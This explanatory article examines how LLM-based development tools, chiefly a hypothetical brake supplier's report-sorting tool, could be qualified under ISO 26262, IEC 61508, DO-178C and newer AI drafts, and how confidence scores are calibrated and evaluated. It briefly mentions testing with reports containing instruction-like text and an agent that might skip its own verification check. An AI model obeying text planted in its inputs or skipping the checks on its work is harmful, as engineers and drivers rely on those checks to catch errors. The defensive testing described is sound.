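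Validation must show that the possible tool errors "either do not occur or will be detected", as Iskande summarises the requirement. The sorting tool gives 40 of the 500 safety-related reports a wrong label with a high score, so a reasonable test set would show that the error occurs, and the threshold does not detect it. A compiler may also fail some tests, but engineers can avoid the code that triggers the bug. The supplier cannot avoid the sorting tool's errors this way, because it cannot control how test drivers describe a fault such as a soft pedal.

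Testing under abnormal conditions is easier. The supplier can feed in reports that are empty, cut off halfway or in an unexpected language, or that contain text resembling an instruction to the model. It can require the tool to send all such reports to a person, and then test whether the tool does so.

Only part of the tool can be developed to a safety standard. Ordinary code fetches the reports, compares each score with 0.95 and stores the label, and a developer could write that code to meet selected ISO 26262 requirements. The model's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, which a reviewer cannot trace to a design in the way the standard expects for software.

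### Repeatable outputs and predictable outputs

Charrier objects that AI results are always approximate and "not deterministic", and so do not really fit the predictability that qualification assumes. Approximation and non-determinism are separate problems that need different remedies.

A tool is non-deterministic if the same input can lead to different outputs. An LLM produces text piece by piece. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable piece.

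Some variation can remain even then. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, attributes it to differences in the computing environment, rounding and parallel processing. The post is a weak source that looks like pasted chatbot text, but programmers know the rounding effect well. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If two pieces of text are almost equally probable, that change can affect which one the model produces.

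For the sorting tool, small variations matter most near the threshold. A report that scores 0.949 goes to a safety engineer, but if it scores 0.951 in the next run, it goes to the quality queue.

The supplier can reduce this variation considerably by running the model on its own machines with fixed software, hardware and settings. With a rented service, the supplier controls only the settings the provider exposes. In either case, it can measure the remaining variation by running the same test reports several times and counting how many move to a different queue. It should also store every label and score, so an investigator can later see what the tool produced without reproducing it.

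Repeatability does not make the tool predictable on new inputs. A perfectly repeatable model might label "the pedal felt soft after a cold start" correctly every time and still mislabel "I had to press further than usual on the first drive of the morning" every time. Fixed settings make that mistake easier to investigate but no less likely, so getting the same label in ten runs is not evidence that the label is right.

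Any new program may also trigger a compiler bug that no test has found. But engineers have better grounds for generalising from a compiler's tests. It applies the same translation rules across programs, so a correct result in one is some evidence about the next. An LLM has no explicit rule for soft pedals that would carry over from one wording to another.

### Pinned models, test sets and checkers

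Defenders of AI tools have practical answers to several of these objections. One is to pin the model by keeping a fixed copy of it, ideally on the firm's own machines. The supplier can then put the whole configuration, from the model file to the threshold, under a single version number. Whenever that number changes, someone has to decide which evidence the supplier must renew.

Pinning mainly helps with increased confidence from use, since the supplier can collect experience with one unchanged tool. It also keeps validation results applicable until the supplier decides to change something. A hosted service with dated model versions offers some of this benefit, but the provider decides when to withdraw a version.

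The drawbacks are that running the model costs money and that a pinned model falls behind newer ones. Pinning also provides no information about how the provider trained the model. The reports can change too. If the supplier introduces a new type of brake, drivers will describe different faults, and the old use cases may no longer be comparable even though the tool is identical.

A narrow use case makes validation easier. Vector (2026), a German maker of automotive development tools, says it builds small AI agents for clearly defined tasks because their behaviour is predictable and easier to validate. The claim comes from a press release, but the reasoning is plausible. An output limited to two labels is much easier to test than a free-text safety analysis. The supplier could narrow the task further by sending all road-test reports to safety engineers regardless of score.

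A partnership between TÜV SÜD and the testing firm QuantPi takes a similar approach to AI in machinery. QuantPi's platform describes an AI system's behaviour with statistical guarantees and stated confidence limits, without needing the model's internal parameters or training data. Such testing could suit a hosted model, which the supplier can only examine from outside.

A statistical test estimates an error rate, but Clause 11 requires evidence that errors do not occur or that someone will detect them. The supplier would therefore have to explain why the remaining errors are acceptable or how it will find them. For the sorting tool, this would be hard without another check later in the process.

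Regression tests can keep the validation up to date when the model or prompt changes. The supplier reruns the tool on its labelled reports and compares the results one by one, because a new model may make fewer mistakes overall and still mislabel brake reports that the old one labelled correctly. Comparison is harder for tools that write free text, since two correct drafts of a requirement may differ in every sentence.

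The tests are useful only if the supplier runs them before relying on the new version, so the supplier needs notice of the change. The labelled reports also become less useful if engineers keep adjusting the prompt until the tool passes the same set, because a good result increasingly reflects how well the prompt fits those reports. The engineers need to hold some reports back for the final test.

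The most far-reaching approach is to leave the AI tool unqualified and qualify a deterministic checker for its output. Validas advises firms that build AI to qualify "the tools and checkers you rely on" and gives the example of a program that calculates a model's accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. Testers can construct cases for every combination of right and wrong answers, including an empty test set, where the formula would divide by zero. The calculation has a complete specification, so testers can validate the program as they would a compiler.

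*Generation and Verification* (2026) describes an assistant for safety-critical automotive code with separate tools for generating, editing and verifying. Developers can run the verification themselves on any code at any time, because "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check". If the AI agent decided when to run the check, it could mistakenly skip the check meant to catch its errors.

A checker improves error detection, which can bring the AI tool to TCL1 if the checker catches every relevant kind of mistake. This does not qualify the AI tool by any of the four methods. The checker is then what has to be validated, which is feasible.

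The solution catches only the errors that the checker's rules cover. Guo has medium confidence that engineers would notice a malfunctioning code generator, because its code would very likely not compile. That seems too optimistic for an LLM, which can write code that compiles and follows the coding rules but requests the wrong brake pressure.

No deterministic program can decide whether a report describes a hazard. If one could, the supplier could use it instead of the sorting tool. People therefore have to check the tool's labels, and Validas points out that achieving TCL1 this way may cost more than qualifying the tool.

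### What the certificates cover

A tool certificate usually combines several of the methods. TÜV SÜD's approach includes evaluating the development process, validating the main use cases and, where applicable, reviewing evidence from earlier use. The certificate comes with a safety manual that the user has to follow. If the manual does not list a use, the user has to classify that use separately.

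Several vendors now sell conventional tools with AI functions attached, but a certificate for the tool does not automatically extend to the AI. Qt Group's *AI Productivity without Certification Risk* explains the difference using its code analyser, Axivion. According to Qt Group's automotive page, SGS-TÜV Saar has certified Axivion for development up to ASIL D. The analysis engine contains no AI. Developers can connect a language model that explains the findings and suggests fixes, but Axivion has to analyse every resulting change again. Qt Group says that current generative models "cannot meet this bar" of full qualification.

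Qt Group has a commercial reason to praise AI-free analysis, but the design does protect the certified part of the tool. Qt Group also claims that an AI tool which helps developers understand findings is outside the scope of qualification, and this is less well supported. If a developer dismisses a real defect as a false alarm because of an AI explanation, the code does not change, and a repeat analysis will only report the finding the developer has already dismissed. The AI has then helped to leave an error undetected, which is TI2. The developer's firm would need someone else to review dismissed findings.

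Vector also added an AI function to an established product. Its VectorCAST 2026, announced in March 2026, includes Reqs2x, which creates software tests from written requirements. The language model is not part of the product, according to Elektroniktidningen's *AI skapar testfall från kravspecen*. The customer chooses, connects and runs the model, and developers must approve the tests. Vector could hardly qualify a model that each customer selects, so the customer remains responsible for its output.

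TrustInSoft (2026) uses AI in its code analyser to generate test drivers, which call the code under analysis, and stubs, which stand in for missing parts of the program. Formal methods then check the code by mathematical proof. This is a strong way to find memory errors, but the result depends on the stubs. If an AI-generated stub for a wheel-speed sensor returns only ordinary values, the analysis may miss what the software does with an extreme one, so engineers still have to review the stubs.

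Siemens' *Achieving Automotive Functional Safety Compliance with ISO 26262* advertises certified chip-design tools on its Solido platform. Siemens says that one program on the platform, the Solido Design Environment, uses AI for statistical yield analysis, which estimates what share of the manufactured chips will work, in a fraction of the time that brute-force simulation takes. A buyer should check the certification report to see whether the certificate covers this function.

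Even so, such a function is much easier to validate than the sorting tool. Engineers can run the slow simulation for a set of designs and compare its results with the AI's estimates. As with a compiler, they have a reference answer that does not depend on anyone's judgement.

Other certificates that mention AI cover products or management processes rather than development tools. In March 2026, SGS's *Neuer Maßstab für KI-Sicherheit* (2026) announced the first semiconductor product certified under ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI safety in road vehicles. The product, a hardware module, encrypts and authenticates data on an Ethernet connection. In August, TÜV Rheinland reported a certificate under the same document for how the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng manages the development of AI-based vehicle systems. Neither certificate would help a supplier that wants to use an LLM to sort problem reports.

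Charrier concludes that AI tools need a human in the loop until the qualification standard changes. Clause 11 does not explicitly require this, and a qualified checker can do some of the human's work. But his conclusion is hard to dispute for the sorting tool, because no such checker exists and the supplier cannot yet use any of the four methods to show that its engineers may leave 8,000 reports unread.

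## What other safety standards and current drafts say about AI tools

Other industries have their own rules for when a development tool needs evidence. The rules in IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, and in the aviation documents DO-178C and DO-330 are more lenient than ISO 26262 towards tools that can miss an error but cannot create one. The brake supplier's sorting tool is of this kind, so either scheme might seem easier to meet than clause 11, but both are older than LLMs. Most of the newer documents on AI and safety concern AI that runs in the product.

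### Tool classes in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 applies to electrical and electronic safety systems in general, and ISO 26262 is its adaptation for road vehicles. Instead of ASILs, it has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Its software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), also covers the tools that engineers use to develop and configure such a system. It divides them into three classes. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a set of slides from UL Solutions, gives these definitions and examples:

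| Class | What an error in the tool can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing to the executable code, because the tool's output does not contribute to it, even indirectly | Text editor, requirements tool that generates no code, configuration control tool |
| T2 | Leave a defect unrevealed during testing or verification, but not create one in the code | Static analyser, test coverage tool |
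| T3 | Create a defect, because the output contributes directly or indirectly to the code | Optimising compiler |

A developer must justify the choice of tools in all three classes. According to AbsInt, which sells code-analysis tools, T2 and T3 tools also need a specification that defines their behaviour. For a T3 tool, the developer needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. The developer must also requalify each new version of a tool.

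The class depends on the kind of tool, whereas the tool confidence level (TCL) in ISO 26262 also depends on whether the surrounding process would catch an error. EL-Sayed considers this a weakness because, once a developer has listed a requirements tool as T1, the standard requires neither a risk analysis nor measures against the tool's errors, even if those errors affect safety. He also objects that the requirements for T2 and T3 tools do not become stricter as the SIL rises.

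LLMs make the T1 problem worse. The examples of T1 tools come from a time when requirements tools stored what people had written. An LLM that drafts a brake requirement is still a requirements tool that generates no code, so a developer could call it T1 and collect no evidence. But a programmer will turn the requirement into code, so a wrong pressure value in the draft may end up in the product. It would be more sensible to treat the draft as an indirect contribution to the code, which makes the LLM a T3 tool.

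The sorting tool fits T2 best, because a wrong label can leave a defect undetected. A supplier looking for less work could argue that the tool only manages reports and belongs in T1. Either way, the class would not depend on how many of the 10,000 reports a safety engineer read. As a T2 tool, it would need a specification, which is already hard to write for a language model, but not the evidence of conformity that a T3 tool needs.

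The standard also accepts experience with a tool as evidence, and developers can interpret this generously. EL-Sayed shows an entry for a SIL 2 product that justifies the compiler as "highly regarded in the industry" and used successfully by the developers on many projects. This falls well short of ISO 26262's conditions for increased confidence from use, which include a systematic record of the tool's errors. With such a generous interpretation, developers could justify a popular LLM by its reputation alone.

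### The draft third edition of IEC 61508

The draft that EL-Sayed described in November 2024 replaces the fixed classes with a method closer to ISO 26262's. The developer first chooses a tool impact class (TIC). TIC3 is for tools that generate or transform something and can introduce errors. TIC2 is for tools that look for errors and can miss them. TIC1 is for tools whose errors have negligible impact compared with human errors, and these tools need no qualification.

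The developer then rates error detection from TD1 to TD3. ISO 26262 uses the same abbreviations but defines them differently. In the draft, TD1 means that a check on the tool's direct input or output detects the errors, TD2 means that a check on data derived from that input or output detects them, and TD3 means that there is neither kind of check. A lookup table combines these ratings with the functional safety impact, rated from 1 to 4, to give one of four levels of required evidence, TUS-1 to TUS-4.

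With threshold routing, the sorting tool would be TIC2 and TD3, giving TUS-2 at impact 3 and TUS-3 at impact 4. Evidence from the tool's history of use is highly recommended at TUS-2, and a verified tool specification is highly recommended at TUS-3. If an engineer checked every label, the tool would drop to TUS-1 at either impact. TUS-1 still calls for a usage plan, a classification and user documentation, whereas ISO 26262 requires no qualification at TCL1.

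TIC1 could become a loophole for AI tools. A vendor might argue that its model's errors are negligible because it misses fewer safety-related reports than a tired engineer. To support this, the vendor would have to measure both on the same reports. Even then, doing somewhat better than a person would not show that the model's errors have a negligible impact.

Railways use a similar scheme to the one in the current edition of IEC 61508. EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, replaced EN 50128 in 2023 and keeps the tool classes T1 to T3. Here too, it would be unclear whether the sorting tool counts as a verification tool or merely an administrative one.

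### When aviation requires tool qualification

DO-178C is the main guidance for software on board aircraft, and DO-330 is its companion for tools. The American body RTCA published both in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues them as ED-12C and ED-215. DO-178C assigns software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effects would be minor, or E if a failure would have no effect on safety.

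Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a joint RTCA and EUROCAE user group, explains that a tool needs no qualification if the developer does not use it to show compliance with any objective. A tool that could introduce an error is also exempt if someone verifies its output independently of the tool.

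The exception is narrower for tools that can only miss an error, because the independent check must also confirm the activity that the tool replaces. If a program searches code for forbidden constructs and reports three, checking those three does not show whether it missed a fourth. For the sorting tool, an engineer has to read the reports, not just skim a list of labels. The same condition determines whether the supplier can claim high confidence in error detection (TD1) under ISO 26262.

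The Forum for Aeronautical Software also notes that typical aviation projects do not qualify their compilers, because system and software tests verify the compiled program. Skipping qualification is reasonable only as far as the tests exercise the machine code. Bagnara's example of the optimised function shows how this reasoning can fail.

### Three criteria and five levels

If a tool needs qualification, its possible effect and the software level determine its tool qualification level (TQL), with TQL-1 the most demanding. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools for aviation software, publishes the full table.

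| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the output is part of the airborne software, and the tool could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: the tool could fail to detect an error, and the developer uses its result to drop or reduce other processes | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: the tool could fail to detect an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

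Criteria 2 and 3 differ in what the developer uses the tool's result to claim. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, gives the example of a program that checks whether source code follows the coding standard. Criterion 3 applies if the developer claims only that the code follows the standard, but criterion 2 applies if the developer also uses the result to skip some other verification step. DO-178C relies on several successive checks to catch errors, and using a tool under criterion 2 removes one of them.

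According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a TQL-1 tool has to meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14. TQL-5 is a "full black box approach", in which the user does not need evidence of how the maker developed the tool. TQL-4 requires a description of everything the tool does, more detail about its architecture, and verification that it meets its requirements.

TQL-5 seems well suited to a rented language model, because the user cannot see how the provider trained the model. If the brake supplier also made level A aircraft brakes and sorted its problem reports in the same way, it would have to qualify the tool. DO-178C requires developers to track and resolve problems, and nobody verifies 8,000 of the labels. Criterion 1 does not apply, because a label never becomes part of the airborne software.

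Criterion 2 seems to fit the tool better than criterion 3, although the supplier could argue for criterion 3 on the grounds that the tool only automates the sorting. When the tool confidently labels a report "not safety-related", the report also skips examination by a safety engineer, who might have found the defect. At level A, criterion 2 leads to TQL-4, so the supplier would need a complete description of what the tool does, which nobody can write for a general-purpose LLM.

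Pothon describes a fallback for a verification tool that lacks the evidence for TQL-4. The developer can qualify it at TQL-5 and limit the claim to what the tool directly verifies. For the sorting tool, the safety engineer would still examine the reports, perhaps using the labels to decide which to read first, so most of the saving in engineers' time would disappear.

### What the tool has to be as good as

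A successful demonstration is not enough even for TQL-5, which requires the user to write down what it needs from the tool, review whether those requirements are complete and relevant to the claim, and test the tool in the environment where it will run. The sorting tool misses 40 of 500 safety-related reports, so it fails if the supplier requires it to recognise every one. It may pass if the supplier allows it to miss 8 per cent, but the supplier then has to justify that allowance.

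*DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, by the test-tool vendor LDRA, quotes DO-178C's statement that a qualified tool must provide "confidence at least equivalent to" that of the processes it replaces. By that standard, the supplier would have to measure how many safety-related reports its own engineers miss when they read all 10,000. A miss rate of 12 per cent among the engineers would support using the tool, but a rate of 2 per cent would not.

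ISO 26262's validation method is less open to such a comparison because it does not allow for undetected errors. The aviation criterion suits a statistical tool better, though the evidence is still not easy to collect. An average can also hide differences in the types of error, since a tool might miss fewer reports than people do overall but still miss every report about a new type of brake.

Other industries can also use DO-330. Pothon explains that its objectives do not depend on the field, but each industry must first declare it applicable and define its own criteria for choosing a TQL. A brake supplier could borrow its methods for testing and documenting a tool, but could not label the sorting tool TQL-5 and treat the TCL3 classification as settled.

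### How the schemes classify the sorting tool

| Scheme | With threshold routing | If an engineer checks every report |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | TCL3 | TCL1, no qualification |
| IEC 61508, current edition | T2 | T2 |
| IEC 61508, draft third edition, impact 3 or 4 | TUS-2 or TUS-3 | TUS-1 |
| DO-178C, level A or B | TQL-4, or TQL-5 if criterion 3 applies | No qualification |

All of these standards and drafts except the current IEC 61508 reduce the evidence a tool needs if someone checks its output effectively. None of them accepts the tool's own confidence score in place of that check. They disagree mainly about tools that can only miss errors. ISO 26262 puts the sorting tool in the same impact class as a compiler (TI2), while the other schemes put it in a lower class.

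The aviation and IEC approach makes sense for a conventional analyser, because an error it misses must already exist and other checks may still find it. ISO 26262's stricter treatment is easier to defend for the sorting tool, because a driver or tester has already found the problem and the tool can stop the report from reaching the people who would act on it.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the advice on AI

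The newer documents are organized around AI rather than tools. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers three situations: AI carries out a safety function, a conventional safety function protects equipment that AI controls, or engineers use AI to design and develop safety functions. The third includes using LLMs to draft requirements or generate code.

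TR 5469 is a technical report that informs and advises. It contains no requirements for a supplier to comply with, as O'Brien (2025) points out in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, a set of slides for the certification company exida. O'Brien expects the report's content to become requirements in the next version of IEC 61508.

The document also seems to cover development tools in less depth than AI in the product. ISO/IEC describes the document's purpose as helping developers to apply AI "as part of safety functions", and no heading in its contents list concerns development tools. One clause distinguishes levels of AI use by their final impact on the system and gives a qualitative overview of the risk for each combination of AI technology and use. This could help a supplier describe its tool, but it is not a tool classification like the TCL.

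Several headings in the chapter on verification name problems that the sorting tool also has, including no advance specification, limited test coverage and unpredictable behaviour. ISO/IEC also notes that mature functional safety standards do not currently cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. This remark is about AI in safety-related systems, so it is not a ban on engineers using AI assistants.

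### The draft TS 22440 series

A successor with the same title, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being developed as a three-part technical specification. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can contain requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of ISO and IEC experts on AI and functional safety is writing the new specification.

Part 1 will contain the requirements. Its scope, according to the German standards institute DIN's project entry, *Artificial intelligence*, includes the use of AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions". TR 5469 names only design and development. The addition of verification matters for tools that review code, assess test results or sort problem reports, because their errors usually leave existing faults undetected. DIN says firms should use Part 1 together with the applicable functional safety standards, so it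 would supplement ISO 26262 rather than replace it.

Part 2 will offer guidance on the same uses of AI, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, and Part 3 will give examples. Part 3 has reached the committee draft stage, in which national standards bodies comment. The Serbian register entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The catalogue Genorma lists only the registration of Parts 1 and 2 as projects on 6 May 2024, and both have probably advanced since.

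The draft's annex on AI tools is of most interest to the brake supplier. In his June 2026 slides, Charrier calls it "Appendix C about AI Tool Classification and Qualification". He does not describe its rules or say which part of the standard contains it, though Part 1 is the obvious place. The public scope statements do not mention the annex.

Its value for the sorting tool would depend on what evidence it accepts. If it allowed a firm to justify a measured error rate, it might become possible to validate an LLM for some uses. If it kept ISO 26262's condition that no error may go undetected, the supplier's position would not change. The committees may also set different conditions for models that a firm runs itself and models that it rents.

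### Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is the automotive document most likely to cause confusion, because it concerns both AI and tools. It is a publicly available specification, a format that lets ISO publish requirements before a full international standard exists. It covers only AI "within a road vehicle context" and the tools that support such AI. O'Brien gives the title of clause 15 as "Confidence in use of AI development frameworks and software tools".

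Clause 15 concerns confidence in the tools used to build an AI model, which may not contain any AI themselves. Suppose a carmaker trains a model to recognise pedestrians in camera images. Engineers use one program to convert the images, another to label them and a training framework to adjust the model's internal numbers. If the conversion program silently drops the night-time images, the finished model may fail to recognise people in the dark.

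Validas' *Tool qualification for high risk AI applications* proposes to analyse such tools using the data properties in ISO/PAS 8800, which include accuracy, completeness and representativeness. Each property becomes a class of possible errors. For the conversion program, "completeness" would lead an engineer to look for missing images, much as the guide words help an engineer look for errors in the sorting tool's labels.

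The sorting tool is the opposite case, because it contains AI and the brake controller in the example is conventional. An error in the tool can leave a fault in the controller, but clause 15 does not cover the tool because no AI model in the vehicle is involved. A supplier that qualified its training framework under clause 15 would have no evidence about the LLM its engineers use to sort reports.

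The two questions overlap if an LLM labels training images for the pedestrian model. The LLM is then both an AI tool and a tool for building AI. The carmaker has to consider how wrong labels from the LLM affect the training data and whether anyone would notice them.

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves firms a lot of freedom. O'Brien thinks this encourages new techniques, but notes that the industry has not agreed how to demonstrate an acceptable level of AI risk. A full international standard is at a very early stage. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, a preliminary work item of 3 March 2026, is the planned Part 2 of a series, and it again covers AI-based systems installed in production vehicles.

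### ED-324/ARP6983

EUROCAE's working group WG-114 and the committee G-34 of SAE, an engineering association, are jointly developing a comparable document for aviation, ED-324/ARP6983. It covers the development and approval of aeronautical products that contain AI, such as a vision system that helps an aircraft land. In June 2026, Charrier said its publication was planned for the end of the year. The same groups published a statement of concerns about AI in safety-related aviation systems in 2021.

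The document will therefore not settle how an aircraft supplier should qualify an LLM that drafts requirements or sorts reports. DO-178C and DO-330 remain the relevant texts for that.

### Which texts bind a supplier

Standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them binding, and carmakers commonly require ISO 26262 in their contracts. In aviation, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C and DO-330 as one way to show compliance with the US airworthiness rules. An applicant may propose another way, but an applicant who chooses this one must follow it in all applicable respects.

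| Text | Status | What the public can read for free |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3 (2010) | Requirements in force | Scope and summaries |
| IEC 61508-3, third edition | Draft | Summaries |
| DO-178C and DO-330 | Accepted means of compliance | Summaries and the FAA's circular |
| EN 50716 | Requirements in force | Summaries |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Advice | Preview that ends in clause 6 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Drafts of requirements, guidance and examples | Scope statements |
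| ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements for AI in vehicles | Scope and contents list |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Outline of the project |

The brake supplier could adopt ideas from any of these texts, such as the aviation yardstick of measuring how many reports its engineers miss. But a customer that specifies ISO 26262 will still expect the supplier to satisfy clause 11, and the supplier cannot rely much on a draft annex in an assessment because the annex may change before publication.

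## Where a confidence score comes from and what it measures

The brake supplier's routing rule depends on the score the tool attaches to each label. None of the standards accepts this score as a check on the tool, but it could still help engineers decide which labels to doubt. How useful it is depends on how the tool calculates it, and two tools that both report 0.95 may be measuring quite different things.

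### How a tool produces a score

A conventional text classifier calculates a raw number, called a logit, for each possible label. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p<sub>k</sub> = exp(z<sub>k</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>)

Here z<sub>k</sub> is the logit of label k, the sum runs over all labels, and the score is the largest p<sub>k</sub>. Suppose a report has a logit of 4 for "not safety-related" and 1 for "safety-related". The score is e<sup>4</sup> / (e<sup>4</sup> + e<sup>1</sup>), or about 0.953, so the report passes the 0.95 threshold.

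The softmax only compares the labels with each other. A report about a new kind of brake also gets two logits, and a gap of three between them gives a score of 0.953 even if the training data contained nothing similar. Training can also inflate the scores. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) explains that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident.

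An LLM uses the same function to choose each token, or piece of text, so software can also calculate a score from the token probabilities of a finished answer, usually by averaging them. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, point out that an average hides a single low-probability token. Suppose an LLM drafts a brake requirement of 100 tokens. The pressure value, which matters most, is one token with a probability of 0.30, and the other 99 tokens each have a probability of 0.99. The average is still 0.983.

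The lowest token probability, 0.30 in this case, is often a better warning, but it can mislead too. If there are several correct ways to write something, the model splits the probability among them, so each gets a low value. A mistake that is common in the training text may get a high probability. Many providers of hosted models also don't disclose token probabilities.

When a model is asked to state its confidence, it generates the figure as text, like the rest of its answer. *ConfTuner* (2025) notes that LLMs are not explicitly trained to do this and proposes a way to train them. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, models have learned how people express confidence rather than how often people are right when they do. A model can therefore give a wrong label a high figure if people usually give that kind of answer with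 confidence.

Another method is to run the same report through the model several times and measure how often the answers agree. If 19 of 20 runs produce "not safety-related", the score is 0.95. For free text, the software first has to group answers that mean the same thing. This method can detect inconsistent answers, but a mistake that the model repeats in every run gets a score of 1. A different model may help catch such mistakes if it does not make them too.

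Finally, a separate model can learn to predict whether the first model's answer is correct. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves (2026) fits a simple linear model to an LLM's internal state or, when that state is not accessible, uses models that read only the text. The version with internal access automated the largest share of the work at high accuracy targets, but it transferred only modestly to unfamiliar datasets. A supplier that rents its LLM would usually have to use the text-only version.

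The separate model needs examples of right and wrong answers. These are easier to collect for code, and *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) obtains them by checking generated programs against hidden tests. The brake supplier has no such tests, and a model trained on the supplier's records would learn to give high scores to reports like the 40 that nobody recognised.

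### Calibration and expected calibration error

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of right answers. For every value p, a share p of the outputs with that score must be correct:

P(output is correct | score = p) = p

With a limited number of cases, few outputs have exactly the same score, so researchers sort them into bins and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

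ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub> / N) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − average score<sub>b</sub>|

Here n<sub>b</sub> is the number of cases in bin b and N is the total. An ECE of 0 means that scores and frequencies match in every bin.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) provide a small set of real bins in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50 per cent chance of resolving, state a probability for each, and then try to resolve them. Removing unclear and already solved problems left 87.

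| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Share solved | Gap | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 0.230 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 0.124 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 0.107 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.041 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.010 |

For the first row, the gap is 0.525 − 0.048 = 0.477, and the bin contains 42 of the 87 cases, so it contributes 0.230. The last column adds up to 0.513 before rounding. The stated probabilities implied about 54 solutions, but the model found nine. How the researchers chose the problems probably made the result worse, because a list of problems for which a model gives high probabilities of success will include many for which those probabilities are too high.

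The ECE depends on the bin boundaries, and the last bin above contains only one conjecture. Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, which needs no bins. It is the average of (score − outcome)<sup>2</sup>, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

### What recalibration changes

If a model's scores are consistently too high, engineers can correct them without retraining the model. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number, T, before the softmax. Engineers choose T using labelled data held out from training. An LLM's temperature setting uses the same calculation, but its purpose is to vary the text rather than to correct the scores.

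With T = 2, the logits of 4 and 1 in the example become 2 and 0.5, and the score falls from 0.953 to 0.818. Guo and colleagues showed that this correction could work well on the networks of the time. It reduced the ECE of one 110-layer image classifier from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent.

Temperature scaling does not change which label has the highest score, so the tool makes the same mistakes as before. With only two labels, it also leaves the cases in the same order, though with three or more the order can shift a little. Suppose one of the supplier's 40 wrong labels marked a safety-related report as "not safety-related" with a score of 0.99, and a correct "not safety-related" label scored 0.96. The wrong label will still have the higher score after recalibration, so any threshold that accepts the correct label will also accept the wrong one.

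If the supplier recalibrated its tool with T = 2 and lowered the threshold from 0.95 to about 0.813, the same 8,000 reports would pass. Recalibration gives the supplier a more accurate idea of what the threshold means, but it adds no information about any particular report.

### Discrimination

Routing requires the scores to separate right answers from wrong ones, a property called discrimination. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

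A score can be perfectly calibrated and still not distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones. Suppose the brake supplier replaces its tool with a program that labels every report "not safety-related" with a score of 0.95. Since 9,500 of the 10,000 reports are harmless, the program is right 95 per cent of the time, and its ECE is zero. But every score is the same, so the AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate the correct labels from the incorrect ones. A threshold of 0.95 sends all 500 safety-related reports to the quality queue, while a threshold of 0.96 means engineers have to read every report.

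Lin and colleagues found something close to this when they tested 14 open models on repairing faulty code. They recalibrated the scores with Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset to held-out data instead of a single temperature. When they used the average token probability and counted only exact repairs as correct, five of the 14 models had all their scores in a single bin out of ten. The average token probability was so similar for right and wrong repairs that the fitted scores stayed close to the overall success rate. The lowest token probability did better, with scores spread over five to nine bins.

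Alves reports the same problem with confidence that models state on request. These ratings can look well calibrated but lack the resolution needed for a threshold. In *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), a test of engineering knowledge about water systems, DeepSeek gave its top confidence level to 71.2 per cent of the questions. Its upper levels matched its accuracy fairly well, but a threshold cannot separate right answers from wrong ones within that top group.

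By contrast, the probabilities that Khaitan and colleagues collected were far too high but still partly separated solved conjectures from unsolved ones, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of at least 0.75, compared with five of the other 70. That ranking could help someone choose which conjecture to try next, but it would be much less useful for deciding which results to leave unchecked, because most attempts failed even in the higher group.

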